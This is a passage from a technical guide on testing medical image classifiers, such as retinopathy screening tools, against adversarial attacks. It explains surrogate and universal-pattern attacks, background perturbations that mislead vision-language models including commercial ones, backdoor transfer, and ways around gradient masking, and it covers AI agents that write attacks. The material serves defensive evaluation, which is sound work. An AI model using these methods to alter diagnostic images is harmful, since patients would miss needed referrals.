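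Models were easiest to attack through surrogates when the developer had trained only the last layers and left the backbone unchanged. Training all the weights made those attacks much less effective. A hospital should therefore ask the vendor which of the two it did. The vendor may be more willing to answer this than to name the backbone, because the answer reveals less.

Arakelyan and colleagues' results may not carry over to retinal photographs. They used photographs of pets, flowers and everyday objects, and attacks through surrogates were weaker on the more specialised collections. Their claim that the backbone attack beats black-box attacks is also weak, because they compared it with Square Attack limited to 10 queries per image, and a hospital insider could send a thousand.

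The best evidence for medical foundation models comes from pathology. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a universal pattern that pushes a backbone's features away from their original values. They computed it on one model, UNI2-h, using 900 small images of bowel tissue, which took about 13 minutes on a single graphics card. They then added it to images they had not used to compute the pattern or train the classifiers.

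A classifier built on UNI2-h correctly identified the tissue type in only 12.27% of images altered with the attack pattern, roughly the same as guessing among nine types. The same pattern lowered accuracy from 97.23% to 25.52% for a classifier built on Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% for one built on Prov-GigaPath, although the attack had no access to either model. To improve transfer, the researchers randomly hid parts of the calculation while computing the pattern, which made it weaker on UNI2-h but stronger on the others.

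The limit was 20 grey levels, ten times the limit in the example threat model for a retinopathy tool. Wang and colleagues describe the altered images as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but Bortsova and colleagues began to notice changes in lymph node images at much smaller limits. Wang and colleagues also tried random noise with the same limit, which barely lowered accuracy. The noise was smaller on average than the attack pattern, so shuffling the pattern would have been a fairer control. Even so, the difference in accuracy is so large that it is probably due more to the pattern's design than its size.

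On images of six other tissue classes from a different collection, accuracy fell by only about 20%. All seven foundation models in the study were also vision transformers, so the results are little evidence of how well a pattern would transfer to another kind of network. Wang and colleagues write that even FDA-regulated systems could be compromised in this way, but they infer this from research models to which they attached their own simple classifiers. A product that combines thousands of tissue images into one diagnosis might respond differently.

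Backdoors might also transfer between models. *BAPLe++* (2026) takes a trigger pattern and a learned text prompt from one medical foundation model and applies them unchanged to another. A hospital whose vendor uses a public foundation model should therefore ask where the weights and any prompts came from.

### Vision-language models and commercial systems

Some newer medical systems are vision-language models, which can answer written questions about images or draft reports. In 2026, *When Background Matters* attacked six vision-language models, including two medical ones, BioMedLlama-Vision and MedVLM-R1, and two commercial ones, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used four public CLIP models as surrogates. CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions and are not specifically medical.

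The attack uses a segmentation program to find the part of the image that matters for the diagnosis. It leaves that part unchanged and alters up to ten squares of background by at most 16 grey levels. The changes push the surrogates' features towards those of an image that contains a false diagnosis, and draw the model's attention from the diseased area to the background. In one example, a model that had reported a possible tumour in a brain scan described the altered scan as normal.

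A language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, giving high marks for subtle changes to important findings. The attack scored 0.68 against BioMedLlama-Vision, 0.48 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 against MedVLM-R1. With a limit of four grey levels, the score fell to 0.33 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.25 for MedVLM-R1. These scores are not miss rates. The paper's text and table also disagree about how far the attack on GPT-5 improved on earlier ones. Still, the experiment shows that someone with only general-purpose public models can influence the medical answers of a commercial system whose weights are secret.

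A retinopathy tool with a fixed set of outputs is a different target because it usually doesn't contain a CLIP model, and a retinal photograph has little background to alter apart from its black border. An evaluator working for a hospital should still include large public vision models among the surrogates, especially if the vendor built its product on one.

### What an attack does to 10,000 people

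To estimate how many patients an attack would harm, a screening programme needs the prevalence of the disease, the tool's sensitivity and specificity, and the attack success rate in each direction:

extra misses = people × prevalence × sensitivity × share altered × success rate

extra false referrals = people × (1 − prevalence) × specificity × share altered × success rate

A hypothetical programme screens 10,000 people, 5% of whom have referable disease, using a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Without an attack, the tool detects 450 of the 500 people with the disease and correctly clears 8,550 of the 9,500 without it. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of the images that the tool would have classified correctly.

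| Attack | Missed disease | False referrals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 90.0% |
| Hides disease, every image altered | 230 | 950 | 88.2% |
| Invents disease, every image altered | 50 | 4,370 | 55.8% |
| Hides disease, random 1% altered | 52 | 950 | 90.0% |
| Hides disease, 100 known patients altered | 86 | 950 | 89.6% |

An attacker who hides disease in every image adds 180 misses (40% of 450), and sensitivity falls from 90% to 54%. If the attacker instead makes healthy people's images look diseased, the tool makes 3,420 more false referrals (40% of 8,550). That is 19 times the number of added misses because there are 19 times as many healthy people. Referrals would more than triple, from 1,400 to 4,820, and the clinic would notice within days. It might take much longer to notice the 180 added misses, because those patients would go home without a referral.

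Altering a random 1% of images adds only about two misses. Of the 100 people affected, only five are likely to have the disease, and the tool would already miss one of those five about half the time. An attacker with access to patient records could do more harm by altering the images of 100 people known to have the disease, which would cause 36 extra misses.

The attack lowers average accuracy only from 90.0% to 89.6%, and accuracy measured in an audit of 1,000 patients would typically be off by about one percentage point by chance. If the attacker has only one victim, the programme's accuracy changes by less than a hundredth of a point, but that person's risk of a missed diagnosis rises from 10% to 46%. The hospital should therefore report the attack success rate among detected patients and let readers apply it to the number of victims they consider plausible.

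The 40% figure is an assumption, and a hospital should replace it with its own measurements. These will probably differ between attacks that cause misses and attacks that cause false alarms. For example, a tool whose scores for diseased eyes cluster just above the threshold may be easy to push towards a miss and hard to push towards a false alarm.

### One model at many sites

Suppose 20 programmes of this size, each with its own staff and cameras, all use the same version of one vendor's classifier. If someone finds a way to make the classifier miss disease, the same method will probably work at all 20 sites, and altering every image would cause 3,600 extra misses. With a universal pattern, the attacker wouldn't need to repeat the computation.

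Using different classifiers would spread the risk without necessarily reducing the average harm. Suppose a new attack has a 10% chance of working on any given model. If 20 sites use 20 unrelated models, two sites will be vulnerable on average, and a failure at all 20 is practically impossible. If they share one model, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that all 20 are vulnerable at once. A health service can redirect patients from two failing sites much more easily than from 20.

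Two vendors' products may fail on the same adversarial images if both were built from the same ImageNet weights, even if their architectures differ, as the retinal AUC of 0.24 shows. A health service that buys from two vendors to spread its risk should ask each vendor exactly which backbone release it used.

Sites with the same classifier can still differ in exposure if they use different thresholds, and the attacker has to get access to the images at every site. A shared model also lets the vendor correct a weakness everywhere with a single update, provided someone at one of the sites has found and reported it.

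### Where a human reader helps

The calculation assumes that the tool's answer is final, as it is with IDx-DR, which is used autonomously. Other programmes use the software for triage, to decide which images a person reads, or as a second reader alongside a person who reads every image. Each arrangement protects against a different attack.

In the triage example, a grader checks every positive and a random 10% of the negatives, as proposed for England. In the second-reading example, the programme refers anyone whom either the person or the software flags. The calculations assume that human readers have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, make their mistakes independently of the software, and are not affected by the perturbation. The table shows how many errors the attack on all 10,000 images adds to each programme's usual errors.

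| Use of the software | Extra misses if the attacker hides disease | Extra false referrals if the attacker invents it |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 180 | 3,420 |
| Triage | 146 | 308 |
| Second reading | 18 | 3,078 |

Triage removes most of the false referrals because a grader looks at every image that the attack has turned positive. This increases the number of images graders have to read from 2,260 to 5,338. But only about 18 of the 180 people whose disease the attack hides end up in the random sample.

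When the software serves as a second reader, a person also looks at every image, so disease hidden from the software is missed only if that person overlooks it too. The software can still cause false referrals because its flag alone is enough for a referral. A programme could ask another reader to settle disagreements, which would remove many false referrals but also let some of the hidden disease through.

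In radiology, triage can also mean moving suspicious scans to the front of the queue. A person still reads every scan, so an attacker who hides disease causes a delay. A delay of a few days may not matter for diabetic retinopathy but could be fatal for a collapsed lung.

These figures may overstate how well human readers perform, because a person who sees the software's negative result before looking at the photograph may search it less carefully. If this lowered the reader's sensitivity from 90% to 70% for the affected patients, second reading would leave 54 of the 180 without a referral. The hospital can avoid this by having the person record a diagnosis before seeing the software's result.

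The assumption that the attack doesn't affect readers holds only if the change leaves the visible signs of disease unchanged. Zhou and colleagues tested images in which those signs were altered, using generative adversarial networks (GANs), programs that learn to produce realistic images, to insert cancer into mammograms or remove it. These images are therefore not adversarial examples in the strict sense.

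The classifier had an AUC of 0.82 on real mammograms. It correctly classified 44 of 74 images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. It then labeled 42 of those 44 images negative after the GAN removed the cancer, and 209 of those 319 positive after the GAN inserted some. Overall, the manipulation reversed 251 of 363 correct results (69.1%). In a sense the classifier was working properly, since its labels matched what the altered images appeared to show.

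Five breast imaging specialists looked at 436 mammograms, half of them fake, and said whether each was real. They identified between 29% and 71% of the fakes. Their scores had no clear relation to experience, as the radiologist with 14 years in the field scored lowest and one with seven scored highest. Some of the detections were close to guesswork, since the least experienced reader called 44% of the fakes fake but also 39% of the real images.

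Zhou and colleagues also tried training the readers by showing them 100 real images beside their fake versions, with the differences marked in a third picture. They then repeated the test with new images. Two readers got better at spotting fakes, from 51% to 65% and from 35% to 51%. Two hardly changed, and the least experienced reader fell from 44% to 27%. One of the readers who improved also became worse at recognising real mammograms, from 65% to 49%, and so may just have become more inclined to call any image fake.

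Such suspicion would be a problem in a clinic, where altered images should be rare. The best reader identified 71% of the fakes and wrongly doubted 6% of the real images. If 100 of 10,000 mammograms were fake, that reader would catch 71 of them and wrongly doubt 594 real ones.

The radiologists in the study didn't give diagnoses, so the results don't show how many cancers they would have missed. A reader who accepts an image with the cancer removed as genuine would probably conclude, like the software, that the patient is healthy, so a second reading would offer little protection. Zhou and colleagues expect readers to do better against ordinary adversarial noise, because the software's wrong answer would contradict what they can see. That safeguard is missing in autonomous use, where nobody looks at the image.

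## Checking whether the robustness estimate can be believed

Robust accuracy measured by attacks is an upper bound, so a reader needs some idea of how far below it the true worst case could be. Occasionally a proof provides a lower bound. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a handwritten-digit classifier and measured a robust accuracy of 93.96%. The model came with a proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%, so the measured figure was at most 0.64 percentage points too high.

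A hospital will rarely have a proof that its classifier is robust. Carlini and colleagues explain that proof methods usually work only on networks designed for them, and that a proof covers only the images it was computed for. Without a proof, the evaluator has to judge whether the attacks work properly. A faulty attack often produces results that a sound one couldn't, and the evaluator can look for these before publishing a robustness estimate.

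### Results to expect from a working attack

The table adapts the main checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend. The last column gives likely causes, not certain ones.

| Check | Expected result | Likely cause if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Set ε to zero | The tool's ordinary accuracy | A fault in the labels or the testing software |
| Raise ε | The attack succeeds on more photographs | The search is too short, or the measure is unsuitable |
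| Compare PGD with FGSM, using the target's own gradients | PGD succeeds at least as often | A bad step size, or a search that gets stuck |
| Compare white-box attacks with query and transfer attacks | White-box attacks succeed at least as often | Hidden gradients |
| Try 10,000 or more random patterns on each photograph | Fewer successes than the white-box attack | Hidden gradients |
| Double the number of steps or queries | Almost no new successes | The search stopped too early |
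| Remove the limit on ε | The attack always succeeds | A fault in the attack |

The attack's success rate should rise with the limit ε, because a limit of four grey levels permits every change that a limit of two does. If an attack fools the tool on 40 photographs at two levels and on 35 at four, it has missed at least five errors at the larger limit. The evaluator can correct the count by including every success at two levels in the total for four, but the attack still needs repair because it has probably missed other errors too.

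The comparison between PGD and FGSM applies only when both attacks use the target model's gradients. When the attacks are computed on surrogate models, FGSM can do more damage than PGD, as it did to some of Bortsova and colleagues' retinal models.

With no limit on ε, an attacker could replace a photograph of a diseased eye with one of a healthy eye. This wouldn't be an adversarial example, but the attack software should still find some image that the tool clears. A limit of 128 grey levels still lets an attacker turn every photograph into the same flat grey picture. The tool must then give every patient the same answer, so it can't be right about both diseased and healthy eyes. If a report shows good sensitivity and specificity at that limit, something is wrong with the test.

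As with transfer attacks, first testing the attack on a model known to be vulnerable shows whether its failure against the commercial tool is evidence of robustness.

These checks are much better at exposing a bad test than at confirming a good one, so passing them all doesn't prove that the estimate is right. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn that some completely ineffective defences probably satisfy every item. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection to a shorter list of five warning signs, which researchers had started to use to prove that a model wasn't hiding its gradients.

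### Hidden gradients

Some models give FGSM and PGD a gradient that is zero, random or misleading, although small changes to the image can still cause errors. Researchers call this gradient masking, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can cause it:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step such as rounding.
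- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence alters the image or the network at random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use after a very long chain of calculations.

The four-pixel toy model from the first section shows how rounding does this. The model multiplies the pixels by 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, adds the results, subtracts 43 and flags any score above 0. Suppose it first rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 3. The image 120, 64, 200, 90 becomes 120, 63, 201, 90, and the score is 2.3. Rounding removes any tiny change to a pixel, so the gradient is zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged, and the model appears perfectly robust.

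Athalye and colleagues get around this by calculating the score with the rounding but the gradient without it. If g is the rounding step and f the rest of the model, they use

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

This works because g(x) is close to x. In the toy model, the gradient is again the list of multipliers, and FGSM with ε = 2 produces 118, 66, 198, 92. The model rounds these to 117, 66, 198, 93 and gives a score of −1.9, so it no longer flags the image. The rounding had kept the attack from finding this change but had not protected the model against it.

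For a model that behaves randomly, the attack averages the gradient over many runs. Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the random choices first. If the attack still fails, the randomness isn't the cause.

Hidden gradients were common in published work. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a major machine-learning conference in 2018, all said to resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

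A commercial tool may hide its gradients without containing any defence. Its resizing code may return no gradient, for example, or its output may be too confident. Many tools turn a raw score z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a diseased eye, the gradient of the usual loss is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p) · ∇ₓz

When the classifier's logit z is 20, its predicted probability p differs from 1 by about two billionths. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can turn this difference into zero, which makes the gradient of the loss zero. The evaluator can avoid the problem by having the attack optimize z instead of the loss.

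If a vendor supplies gradients through an interface, the evaluator can test whether they are useful by comparing the score change they predict for a small step with the actual change when the altered photograph is submitted. In the original toy model, pushing each pixel one level in the damaging direction should lower the score by 1.4. If a tool's score barely changes after such a step, or moves the wrong way, the evaluator will learn little about its robustness from running PGD with those gradients.

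### AutoAttack when the weights are available

An evaluator with the weights should start with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to run without manual tuning. It combines four attacks and counts a photograph as a failure if any of them succeeds:

1. A version of PGD that uses the standard loss and adjusts its own step size.
2. The same method with a different loss, aimed at one wrong class after another.
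3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
4. Square Attack with 5,000 queries, which uses no gradients.

The first two attacks start with large steps of 2ε. At set points, they halve the step size and return to the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of recent steps increased the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to guess a step size, and a badly chosen one is a common reason PGD fails.

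Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that were supposed to be robust. For 48 of them, it found a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The table shows three models that classify small everyday photographs, tested with attacks that could change each pixel by at most about eight grey levels.

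| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.1% | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| PGD variant, standard loss | 44.8% | 79.7% | 40.0% |
| PGD variant, second loss | 44.3% | 41.2% | 32.3% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 40.7% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 48.0% | 20.4% |
| Worst case over all four | 44.0% | 40.2% | 18.5% |
| Developers' own figure | 47.0% | 43.2% | 52.4% |

Model A is adversarially trained and behaves as expected. The three gradient-based attacks roughly agree, and Square Attack is less effective. Model B would look almost invulnerable if tested only with the standard loss, because its gradients vanish. Model C fails the comparison between white-box and query attacks, because Square Attack does far more damage than the gradient-based attacks. Its worst-case estimate of 18.5% may still be much too high, because Square Attack is the only one of the four attacks that clearly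 works on it.

AutoAttack needs adjusting for many screening tools. Its second loss is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other output) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the raw output for the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest outputs. The division stops a model from hiding its gradient by multiplying all its outputs by a large number. But a tool that only chooses between referral and no referral has no third output, and the targeted version that AutoAttack normally runs also needs a fourth. The evaluator can attack the difference between the two raw outputs instead, and should list which of the attacks actually ran.

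Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. It isn't tailored to a particular tool's preprocessing or quality filter, so finding the worst case for the whole tool still requires writing an adaptive attack.

### Typical scores for medical models

An evaluator also needs to know which results are plausible. The first section gave the range of AutoAttack results in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (April 2026). The table gives the balanced accuracy for each kind of image at a perturbation limit of 4/255.

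| Images | Adversarially trained, no attack | Adversarially trained, AutoAttack | Ordinary training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | 76.1% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 83.7% | 73.9% | 0% |
| OCT scans of the retina | 72.6% | 59.0% | 0% |
| Organs in CT scans | 73.7% | 67.9% | 0% |
| Breast ultrasound | 74.8% | 64.8% | 0% |

The study also helps explain the zeros. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary model mistook it for a randomly chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged and the labels looked wrong. Yet a new network trained on them correctly classified 59.2% of unaltered tissue images, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine types. On pneumonia X-rays, accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The network must have learned from nonrobust features, the fragile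 patterns described in the first section, which people can't see.

If a white-box attack leaves an ordinarily trained classifier with 60% accuracy at this limit, the evaluator should therefore suspect the attack first. The comparison is rough because the study used one architecture and images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Its limit was also four grey levels, twice the limit in the hospital's example threat model, and an ordinarily trained model may keep some accuracy at the lower limit.

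Adversarial training noticeably lowers ordinary accuracy, so a claim of high robustness with no such loss deserves extra scrutiny. On unaltered tissue images, the robust model scored 76.1% and the ordinary one 88.6%. But on images degraded by blurring, compression and similar faults, the robust model averaged 45.8% and the ordinary one 24.9%. Pneumonia X-rays did not follow this pattern.

### A success rate that ignored the size of the attack

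Curl and colleagues tested seven networks on skin, tissue, retinal and chest images, raising the limit on image changes from 2/255 to 32/255. The success rate of transferred attacks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% on convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% on vision transformers. They conclude that success is largely independent of how much an attack changes the image.

The flat curve could have a simpler explanation, which is that the researchers used networks with ImageNet weights and didn't fine-tune them on medical images. A network that has never learned to grade retinal disease will misclassify most retinal images even without an attack. Three of the four collections have five, seven and nine classes, so random guessing would be wrong 80%, 86% and 89% of the time, respectively.

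The definition of success makes this more serious. Curl and colleagues count every image that the model misclassifies after the change, including any that it misclassified before. If images that were already wrong stay wrong, then

reported success = e + (1 − e) × s

where e is the error rate on clean images and s is the share of correct answers that the attack reverses. A reported rate of 79% could mean that the model was wrong about 20% of clean images and the attack reversed 74% of its correct answers. It could also mean that the model was already wrong about 75% and the attack reversed only 16% of the rest. Curl and colleagues give no clean accuracy, so a reader can't tell which is closer.

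The attacks did have some effect, since white-box attacks on the same convolutional networks reached success rates of 93% to 94%. A nearly flat curve at that height is less surprising, because a white-box attack may already fool the networks on almost every image at the smallest limit. The flat curve for the transferred attacks is harder to explain, because their success rate could have risen much further. Six different methods also had nearly the same success rate, between 80.5% and 81.4%, as they might if the networks made most of these errors before any attack.

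The seventh method, an ensemble, reached 92.3% in the setting labelled black-box. But it combined the gradients of all the models in a family, and the targets came from the same family. Unless each target was left out of its own ensemble, the attack used the target's gradients and wasn't black-box.

Running the models once with ε at zero would settle most of this. Anyone can do it, because Curl and colleagues have published their code and data. Until someone does, the study is weak evidence about how perturbation size affects medical classifiers. Its advice to report image quality alongside the success rate is sensible whatever the baseline is.

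### An accuracy that rose under attack

Ghamizi and colleagues found a stranger result with chest X-rays. When they raised ε above half a grey level, the 1-robust accuracy (how often the top-ranked disease is correct under attack) rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. The 3-robust accuracy fell, as expected, from 34.56% to 13%.

They suggest that 25 steps of PGD were too few to search the larger space. This is plausible, and they found that extra steps made little difference at the smallest limit, where there is less to search. Repeating the attack at the larger limits with 50, 100 and 200 steps would test this explanation.

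A second possibility is that PGD was optimizing the wrong objective. An attack can increase the total loss over 18 diseases without moving the correct one from the top of the list. Another experiment supports this explanation. When PGD was aimed at diseases that rarely occur together, the 1-robust accuracy of the model trained on the NIH collection fell to 2.69%, compared with 13.78% under the untargeted attack. If both attacks used the same limit, the untargeted one missed many errors it could have caused.

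Some transferred attacks also beat white-box ones. The model trained on three collections together had a 1-robust accuracy of 4.78% when PGD used that model's own gradients, but only 2.25% when the attack came from the NIH model. The test used thousands of X-rays, so this gap is too large to be chance. For three of the six targets, every transferred attack beat the white-box attack.

The transferred results are also odd because they hardly depended on which model the attack came from. The five transferred attacks gave accuracies between 2.25% and 2.53% for the combined model, and between 15.66% and 15.81% for the NIH model. Attacks from different surrogates would normally differ in strength. One would expect such similar results if the transferred changes did almost nothing, in which case these numbers are close to the accuracy on clean X-rays.

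That would also explain why accuracy rose with ε. If the combined model put the correct disease first in only about 2% of clean X-rays, an attack that scrambled its ranking could raise accuracy. Picking one of 18 diseases at random is right 5.6% of the time when a patient has one disease.

Such a low baseline is possible even though all the models had an average AUC above 0.79. The AUC compares different patients' scores for one disease, while 1-robust accuracy compares one patient's scores for different diseases. If a model gives everyone a high score for one common finding, that finding can rank first for every patient even when the model ranks patients well for each disease. Ghamizi and colleagues used raw scores for this measure and note that each disease has its own best threshold, so this could well have happened.

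The paper reports no clean k-accuracy, so its conclusion that the NIH model is ten times more robust than the one trained on CheXpert, another X-ray collection, may partly reflect how the two models rank diseases on ordinary X-rays. The same doubt applies to its claim that some models resist attacks that earlier studies found always succeeded.

### Counting each photograph once

In an invented example, a hospital tests one photograph from each of 230 patients with referable retinopathy, and its tool flags 200 of them. Three attacks then try to make the tool miss the disease in those 200 photographs. The first succeeds on 30, the second on 24 and the third on 20. More than one attack succeeds on some photographs, and at least one succeeds on 48.

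An evaluator who reported only the best attack would say that 170 of the 200, or 85%, survived. Averaging the three attacks would give an even more flattering 88%. But an attacker can choose a different method for each photograph, so only 152, or 76%, survived the test. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-example count:

share surviving = (1/n) · Σ over photographs of [ minimum over attacks of c ]

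Here c is 1 if the tool still flags the photograph after a given attack and 0 if it doesn't.

The 76% excludes the 30 patients whom the tool missed without any attack. Sensitivity under attack includes them and is 66% (152 of 230). Both figures are useful, but confusing them means misjudging the tool by ten points.

Another 200 patients would give a somewhat different result. The Wilson interval estimates how different:

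[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.76, n = 200 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 81%. The 85% for the best single attack lies outside this interval. The formula assumes that the photographs are independent. A patient's two eyes tend to resemble each other, so a hospital that tests both eyes of 100 patients should expect a wider interval.

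The interval accounts for the choice of patients but not the choice of attacks. A fourth attack could reduce the surviving share to 50%, which the formula cannot predict. The upper end is therefore more reliable than the lower end. For similar patients, the share that survives every possible attack is unlikely to be above 81%, but it could be far below 70%.

### Zero successes in 300 trials

An attack that fails on all 300 photographs could still have a true success rate above zero. If it works on a share p of similar patients, the chance of no success in 300 independent attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that this attack, with these settings, works on fewer than 1% of similar patients. For n attempts with no success, this limit is approximately 3/n.

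This holds only if each trial is a different patient. When an attack aims to hide disease, patients with healthy eyes don't count as trials. If 300 people come from a screening population in which 5% have referable disease, only about 15 of them count. Zero successes in 15 trials is consistent with a success rate of up to 18%, and the limit is higher if the tool missed some of the 15 before the attack.

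The calculation means even less for 300 queries on a single photograph. The attempts in a query attack aren't independent, because each depends on the ones before it. If the evaluator submits 300 independent random patterns instead, the result shows only that fewer than about 1% of random patterns fool the tool on that photograph. An attacker doesn't choose patterns at random and needs only one damaging pattern.

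In all of these cases, a score of 0 out of 300 sets no upper limit on how often a different attack could succeed. Before reporting that score, the evaluator should run the same software on a vulnerable model and with ε unlimited, because a program that never alters the photograph would also score 0.

### Attacks written by AI agents

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) recounts that most proposed defences have failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. Until recently, designing such an attack was slow expert work that few hospitals could pay for. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how researchers attacked 13 defences one at a time. For each defence, they read the paper and code for possible weaknesses, constructed a loss that gradient descent could use, ran the attack, and revised it based on the results.

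AI agents may make checking a robustness estimate less work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the code of published defences, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images to alter. The agents could write and run programs and revise them after seeing the results. An attack succeeded if it cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

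The best agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of 51 real implementations (about 21%). The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises, breaking 18 (75%). Research code is messier than an exercise, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow programming library.

The researchers divided the task into four steps, which shows where the best agent got stuck.

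| Step | Defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Obtain gradients from it | 22 |
| Make FGSM work | 13 |
| Make PGD work | 11 |

The agents failed on hidden gradients much as earlier human evaluators had. In one case, an agent replaced a step that had no gradient with a made-up step that summed the pixels. The program ran without errors, but the gradient was useless for finding an attack.

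These results date from March 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since, so 21% is best read as a lower bound on what current agents can do. Even then, the agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Attackers can use the same agents, so a vendor shouldn't count on the effort of writing a custom attack to protect its product.

A hospital with access to the weights could ask an agent to adapt AutoAttack to the tool's preprocessing. If the attack succeeds, the evaluator can easily confirm it by measuring the pixel changes in the saved files and submitting those files to the tool. If it fails, the evaluator needs to run the same checks as for any other failed attack, and should also read the code to see where the gradients come from.

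### A model statement

A report should let someone else repeat the test. The hospital should keep every altered photograph, so that anyone with the same version of the tool can confirm the successful attacks within minutes. Failed attacks are harder to confirm because they have to be rerun, so the hospital also needs to keep the code, settings and random choices.

The following statement uses the invented results from the example above and adds more invented details. The attacker is like the employee in the second section, but more patient.

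> In October 2026, the hospital tested version 4.2 of the retinopathy classifier, at operating threshold 2, on the vendor's test instance. The assumed attacker is an employee who can alter photographs before upload and read the tool's scores, but does not have its weights. The employee may change each pixel value by at most 2 on the 0–255 scale, measured in the saved 8-bit file, and may submit up to 10,001 altered versions of each photograph. The test used one photograph from each of 230 people with more than mild retinopathy, none of whom appeared in the training data of the surrogate models used to create transferred images. Sensitivity was 87% without an attack (200 of 230; 95% interval 82–91%) and at most 66% under attack (152 of 230; 60–72%). Of the 200 patients detected without an attack, at least one attack hid the disease in 48 (24%), while shuffled noise of the same size hid it in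 2. Square Attack succeeded on 30 photographs and a label-only random search on 24, each with 5,000 queries, and one transferred image from an ensemble of eight surrogates succeeded on 20. The share of detected patients missed under attack was 11%, 24%, 41% and 63% at limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, and 100% with no limit. Doubling the queries on 50 surviving photographs produced one more miss, which the result excludes. The same software defeated a public retinopathy model known to be vulnerable. The hospital did not test an attacker with the weights, because the vendor declined. It also did not test attacks that create false alarms, changes outside the pixel limit, or tampering with the training data. Other attacks within the stated limits may succeed on more patients.

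## Adding defences around a model that cannot be retrained

A hospital can add defences around a classifier without retraining it or having access to its training pipeline. It can clean each photograph before classification, watch for suspicious series of queries, check photographs for signs of tampering, or classify many noisy copies of each one and take a majority vote. Cleaning and voting also affect ordinary patients' results, so the vendor's accuracy figures no longer apply. The hospital has to measure sensitivity and specificity again on unaltered photographs, with the defence switched on.

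The evaluation also has to attack the defence and the classifier together, because an attack that ignores the defence shows only how well the defence stops people who don't know about it. Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defence is complete, knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model. So if the hospital later adjusts the defence, the evaluator needs a new attack.

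### Compressing or denoising the photograph

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. A perturbation that varies from pixel to pixel consists largely of fine patterns, so compression removes much of it. A smoothing filter has a similar effect because it replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood.

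Preprocessing can also erase small lesions. Dong and colleagues warn that it is riskier for medical images than for everyday ones because the regions that decide a diagnosis usually occupy only a few pixels. Suppose a microaneurysm covers one pixel and is 45 grey levels darker than the retina around it. After a filter averages each block of three by three pixels, the spot is only 5 levels darker, a ninth of its original contrast. A perturbation that randomly adds or subtracts two levels at each pixel typically shrinks to about 0.7 levels, a third of its original size, so the filter weakens the lesion more than the perturbation.

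An attacker who knows about the filter can avoid that loss by moving neighbouring pixels in the same direction. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured how much such knowledge helps, although its test images were pages for AI agents to read, not medical images. JPEG compression lowered accuracy on clean pages by 3.0 percentage points. With compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about it and 8.3% against one who did. For added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so the 8.3% has a 95% interval from 1.7% to 16.7%, but the drop from 40.0% is too large to be chance.

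Attackers can get past JPEG's rounding by ignoring it when they compute the gradient, as in the previous section's toy model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works because filters and JPEG leave a clean image nearly unchanged.

Randomising the preprocessing makes an attack harder, but less than it may seem. One defence deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. It also trains its classifier on these reconstructed images, which a hospital couldn't do. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* repeated the attack used by the defence's designers, which computed each gradient with a single random pattern of deleted pixels and left accuracy at 35%. Averaging the gradient over 40 patterns lowered accuracy to 15%.

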